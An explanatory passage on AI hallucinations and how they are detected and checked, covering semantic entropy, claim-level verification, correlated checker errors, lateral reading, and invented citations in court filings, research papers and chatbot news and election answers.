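| Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon? | "Yes" (4), "Yes, you can" (3), "It is visible" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |

Counting different wordings makes all three questions look equally doubtful, while counting different meanings correctly separates the birthday from the capital. But counting meanings also gives a perfect score to the false answer about the Great Wall, because the model has learned a popular mistake and repeats it consistently.

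Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and its average AUROC was 0.790. Entropy based on the probabilities of the exact wording scored 0.691, and a probe of the model's hidden state scored 0.687. The improvement is useful, but the method still ranks a right answer as more doubtful than a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

The grouping sometimes fails too. A Llama model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program counted these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

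Researchers continue to work on methods of this kind. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) includes a simpler module that looks for words in an answer that are unusual compared with other answers to the same question. It estimates a word's probability as

(count + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

Suppose the answers contain 100 words, 40 of them different. A word that appears nine times gets 10/140, or about 7%, while a word that appears only once gets 2/140, or about 1.4%, and looks more suspicious. The module also counts words with very similar meanings, so that a harmless synonym isn't flagged.

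Even with these refinements, agreement among answers doesn't show that they are correct. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief on the question. That inference is reasonable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that a model can give an invalid explanation with low entropy and high confidence.

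### One claim at a time

Retrieval and repeated questions work better on short claims than on whole paragraphs. A model asked twice for a biography may describe the person's family the first time and their career the second, so the answers differ without contradicting each other.

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for Wikipedia but had little else written about them online. A program then extracted 150 separate claims from the biographies. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program measured how closely the new answers agreed with the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

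A stricter version compares each claim with outside sources. The biography of Margaret Ellery would break up roughly like this:

| Claim | Where to look | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| She lived from 1871 to 1940 | Birth and death records | No match, or somebody else of that name |
| She studied at the University of Leeds in the 1890s | The university's history | Contradicted, since it became a university in 1904 |
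| She patented a blue dye | Patent records | No match |

Only the claim about Leeds is definitely false. A missing record could mean that Ellery never existed or that the search was poor, so the program needs a verdict of "not found" as well as "supported" and "contradicted". An assistant that deleted every claim it couldn't find a record of would also delete true statements about obscure people.

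A checker can miss more false claims in a longer answer. If an answer contains three false claims and the checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each, it has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of catching all three. Splitting an answer into separate claims also leaves its overall impression unchecked, so a checker could pass an answer that misleads with true statements, as some answers did in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop.

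Some systems have the model check its own output, as in the chain of verification that Banerjee and colleagues tested. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* includes this among its suggested safeguards. The method requires no outside sources, so it is easy to add to an assistant, but the check can use only the information the model already had when it wrote the answer.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

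A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If two checks are applied to the earlier 1,000 proposals, and each passes every right proposal and 5% of the wrong ones, how much the second check adds depends on whether both pass the same wrong ones.

| What the second check does with the 49 wrong proposals that passed the first | Wrong proposals left | Share of survivors that are right |
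|---|---|---|
| Passes 5% of them (independent errors) | about 2 | 89% |
| Passes half of them | about 25 | 45% |
| Passes all of them (identical errors) | 49 | 29% |

Statisticians call such shared mistakes *correlated errors*. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend running a formal proof through several checkers in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs and discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

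The independent proof checkers have different authors and use different programming languages. Language models have much more in common, because most of them learn from overlapping text and their developers train them with similar methods. If that text repeats a myth about the Great Wall, a model that writes an answer and a model that checks it may both have learned the myth. Models used as judges also often accept fluent but false answers, which are the kind of error a fluent model produces. Asking one model the same question ten times is the extreme case, because any error it has learned thoroughly will appear in all ten answers.

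Models can still be good critics. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems within hours. It probably helped that a human author's mistakes have no special reason to be the mistakes a model would miss. It probably also helped that a critic who finds a gap can point to the line where it occurs. Other people can then check it, which makes the finding worth much more than a verdict of "no errors found" would have been.

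This suggests giving the checker different information from what the writer had, not just using another company's model. A checker that compares a claim with the guideline may catch a mistake that both models would make from memory. It can still misread the guideline, but reading a guideline is a narrower task than knowing medicine.

### Does a checked answer still count as bullshit?

Sarah Fisher's definition of mindless bullshitting exempts answers that a system has checked, even against a poor source. It therefore exempts EUREKA, which returns a proof only after the checker has accepted it. The model inside EUREKA may write false steps, but the user never receives them as answers.

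Semantic entropy is a harder case because the program doesn't check the answer against anything outside the model. It is like a person recalling a date twice to see whether the two answers match. This is a weak way to assess a memory, but it is an attempt, and Fisher requires only an attempt. The check probably counts if its result affects what the user sees, but not if the program displays the answer regardless.

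Fisher's definition sets no minimum standard for the check, so a developer could escape the charge with one that passed 95% of wrong answers. In the example with 1,000 proposals, 951 would survive such a check, and only about 2% of them would be right. That system would escape the charge as readily as one that used Lean, although its users would have almost no more reason to believe it than if it had checked nothing.

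## What people can do by checking sources and claims

Users can seldom tell how well an assistant has checked an answer, so much of the checking falls to them. Most people start by asking whether the answer sounds right, but this works badly with a language model. Training favours text that resembles good answers, so the model's false answers sound right too. The same test works fairly well with a careless student, who may credit an invented reference to a journal that doesn't exist.

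Some hypothetical figures show why plausibility can be weaker evidence for a model's references than for a student's. Suppose that 80% of a student's references are real, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that 90% of the real ones but only 30% of the invented ones look right. The odds that a reference that looks right is real are then 4 × 0.9/0.3, or 12 to 1, which is about 92%. Now suppose that 80% of a model's references are also real, but that 99% of the real ones and 95% of the invented ones look right. The odds are then 4 × 0.99/0.95, or about 4.2 to 1, so finding a reference plausible raises the probability that it is real only from 80% to about 81%.

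### Five checks

It is better to look for evidence from a source other than the model. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines one reference that an AI model invented. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Nearly every part has some basis in fact. The first author has published on single-session help for teenagers, the other two have written papers with the first, and the volume number fits the year. Even the DOI, the code that publishers give each article, begins like the journal's real ones.

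Suppose an assistant cites this article for the claim, also invented, that single-session programmes reach 60 million American teenagers a year and cut depression by 60%. A reader could check it in five ways, listed roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | Result for this citation | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The DOI leads nowhere, and searches find no such article | Invented sources | Real sources that don't support the claim |
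| Does it say what is claimed? | There is nothing to read | Misquoted and misdescribed sources | Sources that are themselves wrong |
| Is it reliable? | The journal is real and respected, so the citation seems to pass | Partisan, satirical or outdated sources | Errors in good sources |
| Are the numbers about the right size? | The United States has only about 30 million teenagers | Misplaced zeros and confused units | Wrong numbers of a believable size, such as 3 million |
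| Does an independent source agree? | A real review of 50 trials found a much more modest benefit | False claims, even those with a real source | Errors that both sources took from the same place |

The citation fails immediately, and a reader in a hurry can discard it without checking further. The claim might still be true, though, since a model can attach an invented source to a true statement. The size of the numbers and the independent source count against the claim itself. The real review, published by Schleider and Weisz in 2017, found that young people who had a single session did better, on average, than about 63% of those in the comparison groups, which is hard to reconcile with a 60% cut in depression.

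The order isn't strict. Comparing a number with a known total takes seconds, while reading a court judgment can take an hour.

A source can be listed in Google Scholar, a search engine for research, without existing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication and appear because other papers have cited them. To confirm that a source exists, a reader has to open the article itself.

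Even when a source is real, somebody has to read it to check that it supports the claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

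Some errors pass all five checks. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, Nadia Hicks (2026) points out that AI-written briefs sometimes concede points needlessly or drop a client's strong arguments. Every sentence in such a brief could be true and properly sourced, so only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice the problem.

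### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers tend to judge whether a source is reliable by leaving the page, opening new tabs and finding out what other people say about whoever produced it. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call this *lateral reading*. Most people make the mistake of staying on the page and judging the source by its design, tone and list of references.

In one study, ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated websites. One task was to compare the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half the historians did, and most of the students preferred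 the breakaway group. Many of the historians, though experts in weighing documents, kept reading a document when they should have been asking who wrote it.

There is decent evidence that schools can teach lateral reading. In a field study that Wineburg and colleagues published in 2022, high-school students in one American district who had six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual classes. The study included 499 students and used live websites, which makes it more convincing than a quiz about invented websites.

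Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they can't show that such lessons help with chatbots, but there are still good reasons to think the lessons would. People who stay on the page rely on cues such as a confident tone and a tidy list of references, which a model supplies whether or not its claims are true. But an assistant's answer has no author to look up, so the reader has to find a source for each claim outside the conversation and then read laterally about that source.

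### Invented cases in court

The best-known failure to check occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline over an alleged knee injury. In 2023 Roberto Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that the airline's lawyers couldn't find, because ChatGPT had made them up. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. That answer came from the same source as the case, so it couldn't confirm that the case existed. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 fine and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" a line that appeals courts now quote.

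Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings. The count reached 2,334 in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Nadia Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A few involve the people deciding the case. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

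With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem a major one. But the fall may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total at the end of December 2025 as 712. Charlotin has apparently found about 230 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

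Better tools haven't removed the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Invented references in research

In 2023, the doctors Hussam Alkaissi and Samy McFarlane tested ChatGPT on medical questions and asked for its sources. It listed five papers from the early 2000s, each with a number from PubMed, the main index of medical research. None of the papers existed, but the numbers were real and belonged to unrelated papers. A reader who checked only that each number matched a PubMed entry would have accepted all five.

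Fabricated references now appear in published research. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers citing something that didn't exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, caution that the audit doesn't prove that language models invented all of these references. Some may come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale.

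Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall share of invented references without judging each one. They took 111 million references from four large collections and measured the share whose titles matched nothing in scholarly databases. Typing errors and obscure sources also prevent matches, so they subtracted the share that failed to match before language models were in wide use. If 1.2% of references failed to match then and 1.5% do now, the estimate for invented references is 0.3%. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain about 147,000 invented references, though the data end in August and the last months are projected. The method assumes that the other causes of failure stayed about the same.

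A third estimate, reported by Naddaf and Quill, is higher. Nature's news team and a company called Grounded AI screened over 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 contained a reference to something that didn't seem to exist. If the rate across the whole sample held for all of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain one.

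That is about 1.6% of publications, seven times the rate in Topaz's audit for the same year. The two samples cover different fields, and Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would have missed invented references that had neither. The upward trend is therefore better established than the rate itself.

Expertise in the technology gives little protection against invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with such references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports only 30 confirmed invented references in 14 papers, and describes them as "relatively rare in absolute terms". But at SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number of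 invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

The trend in research seems to conflict with the fall in court cases. One possible reason is delay, since a paper published in early 2026 may contain references that a model wrote a year earlier. Another is that an opponent in court has a strong motive to look up every case the other side cites.

### Answers about news and elections

AI assistants usually include links in their news answers, but the linked pages don't always support the claims. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31%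 of answers and included claims that the cited page didn't support. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%.

When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations with links to BBC articles. Two of the quotations were not in any of the cited articles, and the third was altered. Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. In both cases the link worked and the publisher was reliable, so a reader had to open the article to find the error.

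The study has some weaknesses. The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their content, and their own journalists rated the answers. The prompts also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. A "significant issue" could be missing context, so 45% is not a rate of fabrication. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, and today's assistants are newer than the ones tested.

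More recent results come from the American midterm elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got similar results with the web version.

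Voters can easily check what a chatbot tells them about voting deadlines and polling locations, because the local election office publishes both. Since they have to look there anyway to check the answer, they might as well start there.

### Do people check?

Invented references appear in print, which shows that at least some people don't check sources, or don't check them well enough. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, with their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' invented references, even though authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to remove them.

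Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited an article under his name that he didn't recognise. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to find references and independently verified them all, but that a corrupted one had slipped in during drafting.

This evidence can't show how many people check, because references that somebody caught before submission leave no trace. Publishers also seem to catch many. Grounded AI's co-founder says the company's tool flags about ten times as many doubtful references in submissions as in published papers.

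In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid stopped looking at the gauges themselves, and they missed more events than students without it when it failed to alert them. Many also followed its wrong advice even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*.

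In a 2023 experiment at Microsoft Research, Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to choose between cars using an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. People using the model finished faster and did about as well on routine questions. When the model gave wrong information, they tended to accept it and did much worse. Highlighting the figures that the model generated with lower confidence helped people notice the mistakes.

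Trust is also high outside the laboratory. In a survey cited by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

### What checking costs

Skipping some checks is sometimes reasonable, because checking can take up most of the time an assistant saves. Suppose an assistant saves a lawyer six hours in drafting a brief with twenty citations. Confirming that a case exists takes one minute, and reading it takes 15. Doing both for every case takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, so the lawyer saves only 40 minutes overall. If the lawyer confirms only that the cases exist, the saving is 5 hours and 40 minutes, but any misdescriptions of real cases stay in the brief.

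If a check always catches an error, it is worth doing when

p × D > c

where p is the chance of an error, D is the damage if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check. At $240 an hour, fifteen minutes of reading costs $60. If 1% of citations misdescribe the case, reading one is worthwhile only when the damage would exceed $6,000. Confirming that a case exists costs $4, so at the same error rate it pays whenever the damage would exceed $400. Penalties in Charlotin's database include one of $17,200, and the client may lose the case as well. A wrong answer about the capital of a country rarely costs anyone $4.

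As models improve, the error rate p falls and each check is less likely to find a mistake. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lawyer would read for about 250 hours per mistake found. Few people stay alert that long, and the remaining errors tend to be the hardest to see.

This calculation also leaves out the harm to other people. Writers save time by not checking, but much of the harm from their errors falls on others, so they have too little reason to check. Judges complained to Bloomberg Government that invented cases distract them from the merits. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She confirms suspicious references by hand, which she didn't have to do before 2025.

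### Who should do the checking?

Many institutions respond by penalizing the writer. The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a model wrote for them. Tay explains that the policy allows AI tools but holds authors fully responsible for everything they submit. The UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. People agree less about the penalties. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) quotes the professor Jim Miller, who compares an invented reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit.

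The EBU and BBC put more of the burden on developers. They argue that AI companies haven't made reducing errors a priority, and want them to publish their error rates regularly for each language and market. Charlotin, too, told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing also supports this view, since users don't choose how developers grade their models.

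Each side is right about different errors. A developer can have software look up every citation before the user sees it, which takes far less work than having millions of users do it one at a time. The software isn't yet accurate enough to rely on alone. In a test by Badalova and Mayr, the most sensitive of five reference checkers caught 32 of 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. But an assistant could at least mark the references it couldn't find, so that users know which ones to check.

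Deciding whether a case supports an argument is harder to automate, and the person who signs the brief best understands the argument and the consequences of a mistake. A court can fairly expect a lawyer to read a case before citing it. It is harder to expect the same of someone who asked a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer, and people without lawyers account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database.
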